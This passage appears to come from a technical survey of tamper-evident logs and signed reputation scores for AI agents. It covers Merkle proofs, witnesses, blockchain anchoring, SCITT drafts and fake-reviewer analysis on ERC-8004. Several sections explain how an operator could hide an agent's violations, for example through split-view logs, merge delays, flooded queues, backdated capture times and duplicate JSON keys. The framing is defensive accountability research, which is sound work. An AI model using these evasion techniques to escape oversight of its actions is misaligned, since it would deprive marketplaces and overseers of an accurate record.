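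New identities start with little influence under this scheme, which reduces the benefit of repeatedly switching identities. MolTrust goes further and ties violations to the operator, so a new agent inherits its operator's bad record. This works only if the operator cannot easily replace its own identity.

MolTrust also requires two signatures on each interaction record. Kroehl argues that this forces a forger to compromise a key instead of inventing an identity. That is true if the forger has to impersonate a known counterparty, but otherwise an operator can generate both keys itself. MolTrust therefore penalizes agents whose endorsements come from fewer than three business areas. Its registry had only dozens of agents when Kroehl wrote, and Kroehl says the thresholds remain untested under attack.

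Real counterparties can also invent events. A service that uses Sello could sign a second receipt for something that happened only once. The owner's software merges receipts if their main details match and their timestamps are the same to the second, but a dishonest service can change the timestamp.

### Fake reviewers on ERC-8004

The ERC-8004 feedback registries show how serious fabrication can become when an entry needs no proof that anything happened. Xiong and colleagues combined the registries' records with linked files, transaction fees and payment data. They found that the registries met none of the four conditions they set for a score to serve as a trust signal: its values must measure the same thing on the same scale, a few hostile entries must not be able to move it at will, each entry must reflect a real interaction, and manipulation must cost more than it can gain.

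Values had no common scale. On Base, 730 of the 764 values above 100 were revenue figures. Even among values labelled "review", some people on Ethereum appeared to rate agents out of 5 and others out of 100.

A single entry could also move an average almost anywhere. If an agent has n ratings with mean m, one further rating v moves the mean to a target t when:

v = (n + 1)t − nm

The registry accepts positive or negative values as large as 10³⁸. The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 ratings and a mean of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that mean to zero. Capping values at 100 would not solve the problem, because in the study's simulation with this cap, the median agent needed only one extra rating of 100 to reach a mean of 90. On Base, such a rating cost about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent had received 70 cents in payments, or 259 times as much.

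| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback entries | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Entries with no payment proof or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Scored entries from suspected fake reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents affected by those entries | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |

Xiong and colleagues checked whether reviewers on Base were genuine customers who had not bothered to attach proof. They looked for any past transfer of the type that x402, a payment protocol for agents, uses with the digital currency USDC. Only 6.2% of reviewers had made one. Some of the others may have used a free service or paid in another way, but it is hard to believe that most reviewers were paying customers.

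To identify fake reviewers, the researchers traced which account first sent money to each reviewer and grouped reviewers whose money came from the same source. Shared funding does not prove coordination, because a company can fund accounts for many unrelated customers. However, the largest groups reviewed one agent after another with the same scores and labels, which strengthens the suspicion. On Base, one reviewer submitted 1,181 entries about a single agent.

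Among agents that also had other ratings, suspicious feedback raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain. The lower scores could come from attacks on rivals or from automated reviewers that give nearly every agent a middling score, but the study does not establish which.

Xiong and colleagues recommend tying feedback to a settled payment or a confirmed task, limiting the influence of accounts with a common funder, and replacing the mean with a more robust average. Requiring proof of payment would remove the cheapest fabrications. But an operator that pays its own agent from a second account gets the money back, minus fees, so a large payment isn't necessarily strong evidence of a real customer.

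### Events that still go unrecorded

An agent can act without using any service that writes receipts. In Sello, the owner then finds an empty log, just as if the agent had done nothing. Figuera sketches a partial remedy in which selected services would send signed "heartbeats" at fixed intervals, whether or not the agent called them. A missing heartbeat would suggest that someone was blocking records. An unbroken series would show that the connection to those services worked, but the agent could still be acting elsewhere.

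A log that no single party can suppress can still fail if two parties collude. Figuera proposes using many independent services. If a real purchase involves a shop, a bank and a delivery company, a false receipt from the shop will lack matching receipts from the other two. This check is useful for complex transactions, but it doesn't help when an action involves only one service.

Services also have little reason to sign receipts. Figuera reports that no service has adopted Sello and expects none to do so without a new incentive. A receipt takes only about 0.45 milliseconds to create and occupies 467 bytes, so overhead is not the main obstacle. A service that signs receipts gives others evidence they can use, some of which may concern its own errors. Krishanamachari and Rajesh see a similar problem with voluntary reports: each participant benefits from others' reports but bears the burden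 of making its own, and honest participants may fear that dishonest rivals will overtake them.

One proposal is to give regular reporters better placement in search results or lower fees. This would encourage reporting, but not necessarily of bad news. Figuera suggests that payment systems could withhold settlement until a service issues a receipt. That is a stronger incentive because the service loses money by staying silent, but it covers only paid actions. For other actions, Iftode recommends contracts that specify which events the parties must record, so that omitting one is a breach. Enforcing such a contract still requires independent evidence that an event is missing.

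### Permanent records and the right to erasure

A log that nobody can edit conflicts with laws that let people demand the erasure of their personal data, such as Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Replacing a person's name with its hash does not solve this, because anyone with a list of likely names can hash each one and look for a match.

Kroehl proposes keyed commitments, in which the permanent log holds a value computed from an identifier and a secret key, while the readable data stays in a separate store with restricted access. To erase a person's identity, the key holder destroys the key. The value stays in the log, so the log still passes its integrity checks, but nobody can recompute the value from a guessed name. Each person needs a separate key, because destroying a shared key would erase everyone who shared it.

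Kroehl applies this method to the identities of relying parties, though it could also protect people who appear in agents' events. The method works only if the key holder destroys every copy of the key and deletes the readable data, and an outsider cannot verify either step from the log. Kroehl presents the method as reconciling permanent records with the right to erasure, but cryptography cannot settle whether it satisfies the law in a particular case.

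If a Sello owner loses the decryption key, the contents of past receipts become unreadable, but the public part still links each receipt to a service and a token.

Erasing personal data can also suppress evidence. Suppose an event records that an agent sent a customer's file to the wrong person, and the customer asks for erasure. If one key protects the whole event, destroying that key removes the evidence of the violation along with the customer's name. A better format would commit to the name and the outcome separately. Erasing the name would then leave the record of the violation intact, provided the remaining details did not identify the customer.

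### What Article 12 requires

The EU AI Act requires some companies to keep records. Under Article 12, high-risk AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants, must support automatic logging of events over their lifetime. Figuera notes that Article 26 also requires deployers, the organisations that use such systems, to keep logs for six months. An agent that only orders office supplies would not normally count as high-risk.

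*Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, an opinion post by the maker of a verification tool, argues that such logs are useful only if an outsider can check them without trusting the operator. The post recommends signed receipts with sequence numbers and an end marker, so that a file containing entries 0 and 2 is visibly missing entry 1. This is sensible advice, but Article 12 does not require signatures or an independent copy. Sequence numbers reveal a missing action only if the software assigned it a number.

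An operator could therefore meet the logging duty with a record that it writes and stores itself. Iftode's draft includes an audit-block format intended for Article 12, with fields for the action, outcome, model, and hashes of the input and output. Only the operator's side signs these blocks, so the format does not make them harder to leave out.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, July 2026).

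## Keeping the log append-only with hashes, Merkle trees and witnesses

The log operator can alter or delete an event after it is logged, and only someone who kept an earlier hash can detect the change. A good design therefore gives other people the hashes and makes them easy to check.

### Hash chains

A hash chain computes each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(event i, hᵢ₋₁)

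Suppose entry 400 in a log of 1,000 entries records a violation. As with KYA's log, the operator can replace the entry and recompute every later hash, and the new chain will pass every check.

If a shop kept h₇₀₀ from an earlier visit, it can tell that something in the first 700 entries has changed, because the rewritten chain gives a different value at position 700. The log operator can still rewrite entries 701 to 1,000 without changing h₇₀₀. A hash protects only the entries up to its own position, and only if someone other than the log operator holds it.

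*Agent Flight Recorder* reports tests of a hash chain on a log of 10,000 events. The researchers edited or deleted single events at ten positions, and the chain exposed the change at nine of them. It missed the change to the last event because no later event contains that event's hash. They also rewrote the log from each of ten positions onward, recomputing the hashes, and the chain exposed none of these rewrites. Adding a Merkle tree exposed changes to the last event but still none of the rewrites. The results for single edits therefore offer little reassurance about an operator that controls its own logging software, since it would rewrite the whole chain.

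Hash chains are also slow to check. To show that an old entry belongs to the current chain, the log operator has to supply data for every later entry. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) gives a figure of about 800 MB for a randomly chosen event in a log of 80 million. That is 20 bytes for each of the 40 million entries that follow the event on average.

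### A Merkle tree over eight events

A Merkle tree hashes the events in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash remains. With eight events, the hashes are:

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Leaves | L1 = H(event 1), L2 = H(event 2), and so on to L8 |
| Pairs | P12 = H(L1, L2), P34 = H(L3, L4), P56 = H(L5, L6), P78 = H(L7, L8) |
| Fours | Q1234 = H(P12, P34), Q5678 = H(P56, P78) |
| Root | R8 = H(Q1234, Q5678) |

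Practical designs also start the hash input with one byte for leaves and a different byte for inner hashes, so that nobody can pass off an inner hash as an event. The log operator signs a checkpoint containing the log's size, 8, and its root, R8.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular event is in the tree. For event 6, the log operator sends three hashes, L5, P78 and Q1234. A reader who has the event and the checkpoint then works upwards:

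1. Hash event 6 to get L6.
2. Compute P56 = H(L5, L6).
3. Compute Q5678 = H(P56, P78).
4. Compute H(Q1234, Q5678) and compare it with R8.

Changing event 6 would change the root, unless the log operator could find two inputs with the same hash. The reader learns nothing about the other seven events except three hashes.

A consistency proof shows that a later log still contains an earlier one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the reader kept a checkpoint from when the log had six events. Its root was R6 = H(Q1234, P56). The log operator now sends Q1234, P56 and P78, and the reader makes two checks:

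1. H(Q1234, P56) must equal the old root, R6.
2. H(Q1234, H(P56, P78)) must equal the new root, R8.

If the log operator changed event 3 in the meantime, Q1234 changed too. Sending the new value makes the first check fail, and sending the old value makes the second one fail. Once both checks succeed, the reader can replace the old checkpoint with the new one.

Crosby and Wallach call these membership and incremental proofs. They argue that an auditor can safely skip most events, because the hashes above the skipped events still fix their contents. If the log operator has tampered with a skipped event, the tampering will be discovered only when someone next looks that event up.

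### How large the proofs are

Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and therefore one hash to the longest inclusion proof. With 32-byte hashes, the sizes are:

| Events in the log | Hashes in the longest inclusion proof | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 96 bytes |
| 1,000 | 10 | 320 bytes |
| 10,000 | 14 | 448 bytes |
| 10 million | 24 | 768 bytes |
| 80 million | 27 | 864 bytes |

A consistency proof needs at most one more hash. Crosby and Wallach's prototype returned a 3 KB proof for the log of 80 million events. Less than a third of that is hashes, and the rest is presumably the event, the signature and other data. The prototype added 1,750 events per second on one processor core, or 10,500 when other hardware produced the signatures.

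In the worked example, a reader could use about 3 KB of hashes to confirm that all ten violations are in the log of 1,000 events. But these proofs would not rule out an eleventh violation.

### What Certificate Transparency adopted

A web browser trusts a site if one of many certificate authorities has signed a certificate linking the site's name to its key. An authority that makes a mistake, or that an attacker controls, can issue a certificate to an impostor without the site owner's knowledge. Certificate Transparency, introduced in 2013, addresses this with public logs of certificates, where site owners and others can look for any that should not have been issued.

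*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) traces the idea from hash chains for timestamping, to logs that protect entries made before a break-in, to Crosby and Wallach's tree, and then to Certificate Transparency, which brought such trees to internet scale. Certificate Transparency logs use the same two kinds of proof and also rely on outsiders to check the log operator.

The older schemes assumed that the log's owner is honest until an attacker breaks in, and *Agent Flight Recorder* assumes the same. Crosby and Wallach never trust the log operator. Their assumption is safer for trust scores, because an agent's operator could pay the log operator to cheat from the first entry.

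In Certificate Transparency, a certificate authority does not want to wait for a new tree and checkpoint before it delivers a certificate. The log therefore immediately returns a signed promise to add the entry within a fixed period, called the maximum merge delay. Until that period ends, the entry may be missing even from an honest log.

A log operator could exploit this delay to keep recent misconduct out of a trust score. If the operator had 24 hours to add an entry, an agent could leak a file at nine in the morning and still show a clean record at noon. The service that reported the leak would hold a signed promise to log it, but could not accuse the operator of breaking that promise until the next day. An aggregator can prevent this by scoring only events up to a cutoff at least one full delay in the past, but the score is then always a day old.

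### Split views

A log operator can pass every check described so far and still deceive people by keeping two trees. Suppose event 3 in the eight-event log is a violation that a shop reported. The operator shows the shop the true tree but shows the aggregator a second tree with a harmless event in place of the violation. Both receive valid inclusion proofs, the shop for its report and the aggregator for every event in its version, and both keep receiving valid consistency proofs as the trees grow.

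The two trees have different roots, and because every later root depends on event 3, their roots will never match again. If the shop and the aggregator compared their checkpoints for the same tree size, they would discover the split view and could prove it, since the log operator signed two different roots for that size. But the shop may not know that the aggregator exists.

Crosby and Wallach therefore require clients to forward every checkpoint to auditors as soon as they receive it. Otherwise, a client could keep a checkpoint to itself and later collude with the log operator to erase its own event. At least one auditor has to be incorruptible, and the auditors have to compare the checkpoints they receive. Certificate Transparency's design similarly called for clients to "gossip" about checkpoints, but it left the method to future work, as Seyedkazemi Ardebili notes.

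### Witnesses

Witness cosigning replaces gossip with a check made before anyone relies on a checkpoint. The idea comes from CoSi, a protocol that Syta and colleagues published in 2016. A witness stores the last checkpoint it signed for a log. When the log operator presents a new one, the witness asks for a consistency proof between the two and signs only if the proof is valid. For a log of ten million events, the witness stores one hash and checks a proof of at most 800 bytes. Sello and NovaFabric, which records agent runs, both rely on witnesses.

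An honest witness that has signed one version of a log will never sign a conflicting one, since no valid consistency proof connects them. How much protection this gives depends on how many signatures readers demand. Suppose they accept a checkpoint only with signatures from k of n witnesses, and f of the witnesses are dishonest. Two conflicting versions need 2k signatures between them. Honest witnesses can contribute one each and dishonest ones two each, which makes n + f in total. A split view is therefore possible only if:

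f ≥ 2k − n

If a log has five witnesses and readers require signatures from three, the log operator needs one dishonest witness to get two conflicting versions accepted. Requiring four signatures raises this to three dishonest witnesses. If readers require only two, the operator needs none, because it can show each version to a different pair of witnesses. But when four signatures are required, two witnesses going offline can stop the log from issuing usable checkpoints.

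Witnesses also have to be independent in practice. Five witnesses run by one company, or all dependent on fees from the same log operator, may act as a single witness. Readers need to get the witnesses' public keys from somewhere other than the log operator, because the operator could otherwise invent witnesses.

A witness does not read the events, so its signature is not evidence that they are true. A log operator can also still show someone an old checkpoint, with genuine signatures, from just before a violation. A relying party can protect itself by refusing checkpoints older than, say, an hour, provided the witnesses include the time in what they sign.

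### Anchoring on a blockchain

Anchoring means publishing a log's root hash on a blockchain, where everybody can see the same value and the log operator cannot later replace it. *Agent Flight Recorder* groups events into batches and builds a Merkle tree for each one. It then links the root of batch t, called M, to the previous batch:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ, Rₜ₋₁)

Only Rₜ and a pointer to the previous value go on the blockchain. If someone removes an entire batch, the next pointer no longer matches. If one account anchors two different values for the same batch, the earlier value counts and the later one is evidence of misbehaviour. In the researchers' tests, anchoring exposed the second version of the log at all ten positions where the hash chain and Merkle tree had failed to do so.

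However, readers must agree on which blockchain account belongs to the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* suggests that each operator announce its account separately, for instance in a signed document. An operator could maintain two accounts, each with a consistent history, and send different readers documents that name different accounts. A public directory of accounts would prevent this.

More frequent anchoring leaves less time to rewrite recent events but costs more. The researchers estimated the cost for 100,000 events at one event per second, both on Ethereum itself and on a layer-2 network, a cheaper system that processes transactions in bulk and settles them on Ethereum:

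| Events per batch | Time between anchors | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

They measured how much computation each anchor used over 100 transactions on a test network, then assumed prices for the fees and for ether, Ethereum's currency. The dollar figures could easily be off by a large factor if those prices change. Still, at the assumed prices, anchoring the worked example's 1,000 events on layer 2 in batches of 100 would cost about two cents.

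The short intervals in the table help against an outside attacker, who may not control the machine when the next anchor is due. They help much less against the agent's operator, whose software can recognize a violation and leave it out of the log within milliseconds, long before the batch closes. The operator can also postpone an anchor while it decides what to keep, and *Agent Flight Recorder* acknowledges that someone would have to watch for late anchors.

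The researchers argue that a blockchain is worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute have never agreed on an intermediary. They think a hash chain on storage that can't be overwritten is enough for a company's internal audits, and that a shared log may be cheaper and simpler for two companies that have agreed on an auditor. They did not test these alternatives. A marketplace can set its own conditions for admitting agents, including which witnesses it accepts, so it needs a blockchain less than two strangers in a dispute do.

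### Entries that the log operator does not return

Neither witnesses nor anchors can force a log operator to respond to queries. An anchored 32-byte root proves that a log existed, but nobody can recover the events from it. If the only copy of the events is lost or the log operator refuses to hand it over, the anchor is useless for scoring.

A log operator can also return only some of the matching entries, as with the withheld Sello receipts. Search results can be incomplete even without bad intent. Figuera notes that Rekor, the public log that Sello uses as its reference, does not index every field in a receipt, so a search by token may miss entries that are in the tree. An owner may also search one log when some of the receipts are in another.

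Someone who downloads the whole log is much better protected, although the work grows with the log. The checkpoint gives the number of entries and the root hash, so the reader can rebuild the tree from the entries and compare its root with the one in the checkpoint. A missing entry would change the root. The log operator can still refuse to send the data, but then the reader knows that its copy is incomplete. Proving the refusal to anyone else is harder, because an operator that does not answer signs nothing and can blame the network.

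Another approach, Crosby and Wallach's Merkle aggregation, attaches attributes to events so that the log operator can prove a search result is complete. For a trust score, each hash in the tree could also cover the number of violations beneath it. In the eight-event log, if event 3 is the only violation, the root and Q1234 would have a count of one and Q5678 a count of zero. A reader could follow the non-zero counts down to event 3 and skip the half of the tree under Q5678.

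A dishonest log operator could still write a false zero on a branch. But the service that reported the hidden violation would detect this when it requested an inclusion proof, because the counts along the path would not add up. The method therefore works best if services routinely check that the log has counted their reports.

### Two agent logs in use

*Agent Flight Recorder* measured its software on an Apple laptop-class processor with 16 GB of memory, using 10,000 synthetic events that imitate an agent's tool calls.

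With every protection on, recording an event took a median of 47.6 microseconds, compared with 20.3 for an unprotected log. About one event in a hundred took 30 milliseconds because it closed a batch and the software had to sign an anchor. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. In a replay of 38 real events from five coding tasks, the protections added about 14 microseconds per event. These delays are negligible compared with a typical call to an AI model or a web service.

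Much of the extra storage goes to structured fields, which would help an aggregator. When the researchers searched a plain text log for one safety check, they got 79 matches, only one of which was correct. Searching the structured log returned only the correct match. The researchers ran these searches themselves, on failures they had planted, but an aggregator that used text search to count violations could badly miscount them.

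The paper explicitly excludes completeness from its goals, so the log does not reveal actions that bypass the recorder or events dropped before their batch closes.

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a system that keeps a Merkle tree on the agent owner's computer. Zhang calls the recording program a kernel, though it runs as an ordinary program on top of the operating system. An agent submits each action to this program, which checks the agent's permissions, writes the event to a database and updates the tree. Agents run commands outside PunkGo and then report the results. PunkGo checks the format of each report but not whether it is true.

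On a desktop computer with an Intel Core i7-14700K processor and 64 GB of memory, the median time to record an action was 0.7 milliseconds if the action read data and about 1.3 milliseconds if it changed data. The program handled roughly 400 actions per second, which is more than enough for one person's agents. Inclusion proofs at 10,000 entries were 448 bytes, as expected, but took 19 milliseconds to produce because the software first loads every hash in the tree. It also does this whenever it adds an entry, which made a planned test with 100,000 entries impractical. Crosby and Wallach's much larger log shows that Merkle trees themselves don't impose this limit.

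PunkGo protects the record from the agent but not from the computer's owner. In one test, Zhang changed an event directly in the database, and the inclusion proof failed as it should. But an owner with full control of the machine could change the event and rebuild the tree. Zhang excludes this case from the threat model, and PunkGo does not yet publish its roots anywhere.

PunkGo also keeps no permanent record of actions it blocks. Zhang submitted 20 actions, five of which exceeded the agent's permissions, and the log contained only the other 15. Zhang treats this as correct because the blocked actions never took effect. However, an agent that repeatedly tries to exceed its permissions is a worse risk than one that never does. Quadri's rogue score counts such attempts, but an aggregator could not count them from PunkGo's log.

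Designers also have to decide what happens when logging falls behind. Muruaga's gateway blocks the agent if it cannot reach the evidence store. *Agent Flight Recorder* lets actions continue without anchors until the blockchain is available again. NovaFabric never holds up the agent, so it drops or summarizes events when its local queue is full. That choice suits a company that monitors its own agents, but an operator who wanted to hide an agent's actions could fill the queue on purpose.

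### SCITT and a proposed standard for agents

Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) is an architecture for recording signed statements in transparency logs, developed by a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. An issuer signs a statement, such as a claim about a piece of software, and submits it to a transparency service. The service checks the statement against a published policy, adds it to an append-only log and returns a receipt. Anyone relying on the statement can then check both the issuer's signature and the receipt. The service must not show different versions of its log to different people.

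*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) applies these roles to agents. The agent's operator is the issuer, and an independent "evidence custodian" runs the transparency service. The operator must submit one record for every material action. Material actions include moving money, changing a contract, accessing regulated data, making a decision that affects someone's rights, and making hard-to-undo changes to an outside system. Each record gives the action's status (completed, failed, partly completed, reversed or still pending), so it contains much of what a scoring formula needs.

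The custodian must have no financial or operational interest in the agent's behaviour. That would remove the main weakness of a log that the operator keeps, though the draft does not specify who pays the custodian.

Before accepting a record, the custodian checks its signature, sequence number and link to the previous record. It also rejects records that arrive more than 300 seconds after the operator's software captured them. The operator supplies the capture time, which weakens this deadline. The rules require only that the capture come after the action, with no limit on the interval, so an operator could wait a week before capturing an action and still meet the deadline. The sequence numbers also don't reveal actions that the operator never submits.

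Emirdag assumes that the custodian is honest. He acknowledges that a custodian and an operator who collude can invent, suppress or change records, and that anyone who relies only on the custodian's receipts can't detect this. The draft describes no witnesses or anchors. Adding them would make old records hard to change, but it wouldn't make new records harder to leave out.

The draft has no official standing. Emirdag submitted the first version in April 2026 as an individual proposal, and it expires on 15 October 2026 unless a new version replaces it. In May 2026, Figuera found no working group draft that applied SCITT to agents' tool calls.

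The draft also uses a hash chain for each agent instead of a Merkle tree. Emirdag argues that a receipt for a position in the chain gives the same guarantee as a Merkle inclusion proof, but this is true only for a reader who trusts the custodian's signature. A reader or witness who wants to check independently that an old record belongs to the current chain needs data from every record in between. That might be 100 KB for an agent with 1,000 actions, which is manageable, but it would be about a gigabyte for an agent with ten million. A Merkle proof for the larger log would need 768 bytes.

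## What a signature on a computed score proves

An aggregator has now read the agent's 1,000 events and computed a score of 74. When it signs that score, it vouches for a calculation over other people's records, whereas a shop that signs an event vouches for something that happened on its own systems. Most readers see only the score, not the calculation or the records behind it.

### Writing the record so that others can check it

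Fernandez (2026), in *Agent Control Protocol*, specifies how organisations can decide whether to admit each other's agents, and includes a signed format for reputation scores. Once the issuer has fixed the record's fields, it takes four steps:

1. Write the record in canonical form, the one permitted way to spell its contents.
2. Hash the result with SHA-256.
3. Sign the hash with Ed25519, a common signature scheme with 32-byte keys and 64-byte signatures.
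4. Encode the signature as text and attach it to the record.

The issuer can then publish the record or give it to the agent to present.

The first step matters because most such records use JSON, a text format for named values that allows many spellings of the same content. The canonical form that Fernandez requires comes from Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, also known as RFC 8785. It removes spaces between items, sorts the names, writes every number in one fixed way and encodes the text as UTF-8. Suppose the aggregator signs the first record below and a marketplace receives one of the others:

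| Record as received | Difference from the signed text | Canonical form |
|---|---|---|
| `{"score":74,"subject":"agent-17"}` | None | Unchanged |
| `{"subject":"agent-17","score":74}` | Order of the names | Same as the first |
| `{"score": 74.0, "subject": "agent-17"}` | Spaces and number format | Same as the first |
| `{"score":"74","subject":"agent-17"}` | The score is text, not a number | Still different |

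If the marketplace hashed the second or third record as received, it would get a different hash and the signature check would fail, even though nobody had changed the score. The marketplace couldn't distinguish this failure from tampering. Fernandez forbids programmers from signing the output of Go's standard JSON function because Go, Python and TypeScript order names differently, so signature checks would fail when records reached another organisation.

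Number formats can cause the same problem. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), a draft for a proposed network protocol for agents, requires scores from 0 to 1 with at least two decimal places. A score of 0.80 must therefore keep its final zero, but the canonical form drops it. If the issuer signed the text as written and the verifier canonicalized it before checking, the signature check would fail even though the record had not been altered. The draft leaves the signing details to a companion document, which would have to prevent this.

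Canonicalization can also make different values identical. JCS treats numbers as double-precision values, which cannot represent every whole number above about nine quadrillion. An event numbered 9007199254740993 would become 9007199254740992, the same number as the event before it. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing such numbers as text.

The difference between two commands is sometimes lost before canonicalization begins. Zhou (2026), in *CATP*, found this in software that records what coding agents ask to do. One component joined the parts of a command with spaces, so a command that printed "a b" and another that printed "ab" produced identical records. Zhou used synthetic inputs and did not show that an attacker could exploit the fault, but no check on the signed record could have exposed it.

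An issuer can avoid canonicalization by sending an encoded copy of the exact bytes it signed, as JSON Web Signature does, but people and programs then have to decode the record before they can read it. With JCS, the signed record remains ordinary JSON.

### Verifying the signature

A marketplace that receives the record reverses the process:

1. Parse the record and reject it if a name appears twice.
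2. Set the signature aside and canonicalize the remaining fields.
3. Hash the result.
4. Obtain the issuer's public key from a source it already trusts.
5. Check the signature against the hash and the key.
6. Check that the issuer, agent, scale and dates are acceptable.

Duplicate names in a JSON object are dangerous because programs handle them differently. Suppose an attacker inserts `"score":95` before the genuine `"score":74`. A verifier that keeps the last value reads 74 and accepts the signature, while a display program that keeps the first value shows 95. JCS forbids duplicates, but the verifier has to enforce the rule.

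The fourth step prevents an attacker from making up a score, signing it with a new key and enclosing the matching public key. Such a record would pass the mathematical check. As Zhou notes, a key inside a record cannot establish who is authorized to sign.

If all six steps succeed, they show that someone with the aggregator's private key signed a score of 74 for this agent and that nobody has changed it since. The score could still be wrong, because the signature would also verify if the aggregator had misread the log, used last month's formula or picked a number at random.

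### ReputationSnapshot

Fernandez's format for scores, ReputationSnapshot, has ten fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `ver` | Version of the format |
| `rep_id` | Unique identifier of this record |
| `subject_id` | The agent |
| `issuer` | The organisation that issued the score |
| `score` | The score |
| `scale` | 0 to 1, or 0 to 100 |
| `model_id` | Identifier of a model |
| `evaluated_at` | Time of the evaluation |
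| `valid_until` | Expiry time |
| `signature` | Ed25519 signature over the other nine fields |

None of these fields refers to the events behind the score. Someone who receives a snapshot with a score of 74 can't tell whether the issuer read a thousand events or none, which log they came from, or how many were violations. If `model_id` identifies the scoring formula, the reader can at least ask for it. But the issuer could change the code or its settings and keep the same identifier.

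Fernandez writes that any verifier can validate a snapshot "without trusting an intermediary". This is true of whoever delivers the snapshot, such as the agent, a marketplace or a cloud server, because none of them can alter the score unnoticed. However, the verifier looks up the issuer's public key in a registry, and Fernandez acknowledges that the protocol offers no cryptographic guarantees if the verifier starts with a false key for that registry. The issuer is also an intermediary between the verifier and the events, and the verifier has to trust its reading of the log completely.

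The specification lists five checks. The evaluation time must not be later than the expiry time, the snapshot must not have expired, the score must fit its scale, the issuer field must not be empty, and the signature must be valid. The first check only ensures that the two times are in the right order. It does not prevent backdating, although Fernandez says it does, because an issuer could still write last week's date as the evaluation time and next week's as the expiry. None of the five checks rejects an evaluation time in the future.

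A verifier that has snapshots of the same agent from two issuers can compare their scores. By default, a difference of more than 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1 produces a warning, and the verifier decides how to respond. That limit is too loose to help with the agent in the worked example, whose correct score is 0.74. Even a perfect 1.00 from another issuer would differ by only 0.26 and produce no warning. A better test would also check whether the two scores fall on opposite sides of the marketplace's threshold.

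### The ANS Trust Index

The Agent Name Service (ANS), the domain-based registry for agents, leaves scoring to independent companies called Trust Index providers. Under a companion specification, each provider produces five separate scores from 0 to 100 and delivers them in a signed credential. Courtney and colleagues expect several providers to read the same registration logs and publish competing evaluations.

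The ANS log is append-only and offers inclusion and consistency proofs, but it records registration events, such as new versions and revocations, while transaction records, settlement rates and dispute flags come from elsewhere. The log therefore gives a provider cryptographic evidence that a company registered version 1.1.0 of an agent, but not that the agent pays its bills. Some parts of the evaluation depend on documentation. A certificate that verifies the organisation behind a domain raises the identity score, and publishing a metadata file about the agent raises the integrity score.

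The specification doesn't fix the weights, so two honest providers can compute different scores from the same data. In the worked example, one provider might deduct two points for each violation and get 74, while another deducts one and gets 84. With its threshold of 80, the marketplace would exclude the agent on the first score and admit it on the second. Both signatures would verify, so the marketplace couldn't use them to decide which provider had judged the violations better.

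Hood defends this freedom by comparing trust scores with credit scores. Credit bureaus collect evidence about the same person from many sources, apply their own formulas and often disagree. Each lender chooses which bureau to use. In Hood's view, the formula is a provider's intellectual property and a way to compete, so a standard should cover identifiers, evidence and the format of scores, but not the calculation.

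It is also too early to standardize a formula, because a standard that adopted Quadri's uncalibrated weights, or those of Nag and colleagues, would make untested guesses hard to change. Relying parties have different needs, too. A bank may want to exclude an agent after a single data leak, while a shop that sells printer paper may care mostly about completed payments.

MolTrust, which sells a rival agent-verification service, makes the opposing case in its blog post *June 2026. Big names. Big announcement. All that AI. Same trust model* (2026). The post quotes the Trust Index specification as saying that third parties check the signature "without crawling logs or recomputing scores". MolTrust objects that users therefore check who signed a score but not the calculation behind it. It adds that a person can dispute a credit report with a bureau or a regulator, while agents make deals in milliseconds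 and have no such recourse.

The objection about disputes is only partly convincing, because an agent's operator can complain on its behalf. Hood lists dispute handling among the things credit bureaus already know how to do. But a later correction would not undo a sale the agent had already lost, and a marketplace that relied on an inflated score might never learn it had something to dispute.

MolTrust offers a solvency score as an alternative. It publishes the formula and the blockchain deposits behind each score, so anyone can repeat the calculation. This works well for deposits, which are already public and numerical. It is much harder for behaviour, where events may be private and people may disagree about what counts as a violation. MolTrust also says most agents currently have a solvency score of zero, because their balances come from credit grants rather than deposits.

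The two sides disagree less than it appears, because a provider can choose its own weights and still publish them, along with the events it used. Hood recommends a public description of the method, though the draft doesn't require one. A provider that wants to keep its formula secret could publish a hash of it, which commits the provider to one version, and let an auditor run the code in private. The marketplace would then have to trust the auditor, but would no longer depend on the provider alone.

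ANS is still at an early stage. The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced on 23 June that it intended to launch ANS and invited companies to take part. MolTrust's post says, inaccurately, that the foundation launched it in June. The protocol specification is an individual internet draft with no formal standing, and the April version expires on 15 October 2026.

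### A score that points to its evidence

A stronger record for the agent in the worked example would tie the score to its inputs. Suppose the agent's log has 1,003 entries because services accidentally submitted three receipts twice. The aggregator could sign these fields:

| Field | Example | What a checker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Agent's identifier and software version | Confirm that the score belongs to the agent making the request, and see whether its software has changed |
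| Issuer | Aggregator's name and key identifier | Find the right public key and see whether it is still valid |
| Log checkpoint | Log's name, size of 1,003, root hash, witness signatures, 09:00 | Confirm that a copy of the log matches the one named in the record |
| Event range | Entries 1 to 1,003 | See whether the score covers the whole history or only part of it |
| Exclusions | Entries 212, 640 and 871, as duplicates of 211, 638 and 870 | Look up each excluded entry and judge the reason |
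| Totals | 940 completed, 50 failed, 10 violations | Repeat the arithmetic, and locate a miscount |
| Scoring code | Hash of the program | Confirm that a copy of the program is the right version |
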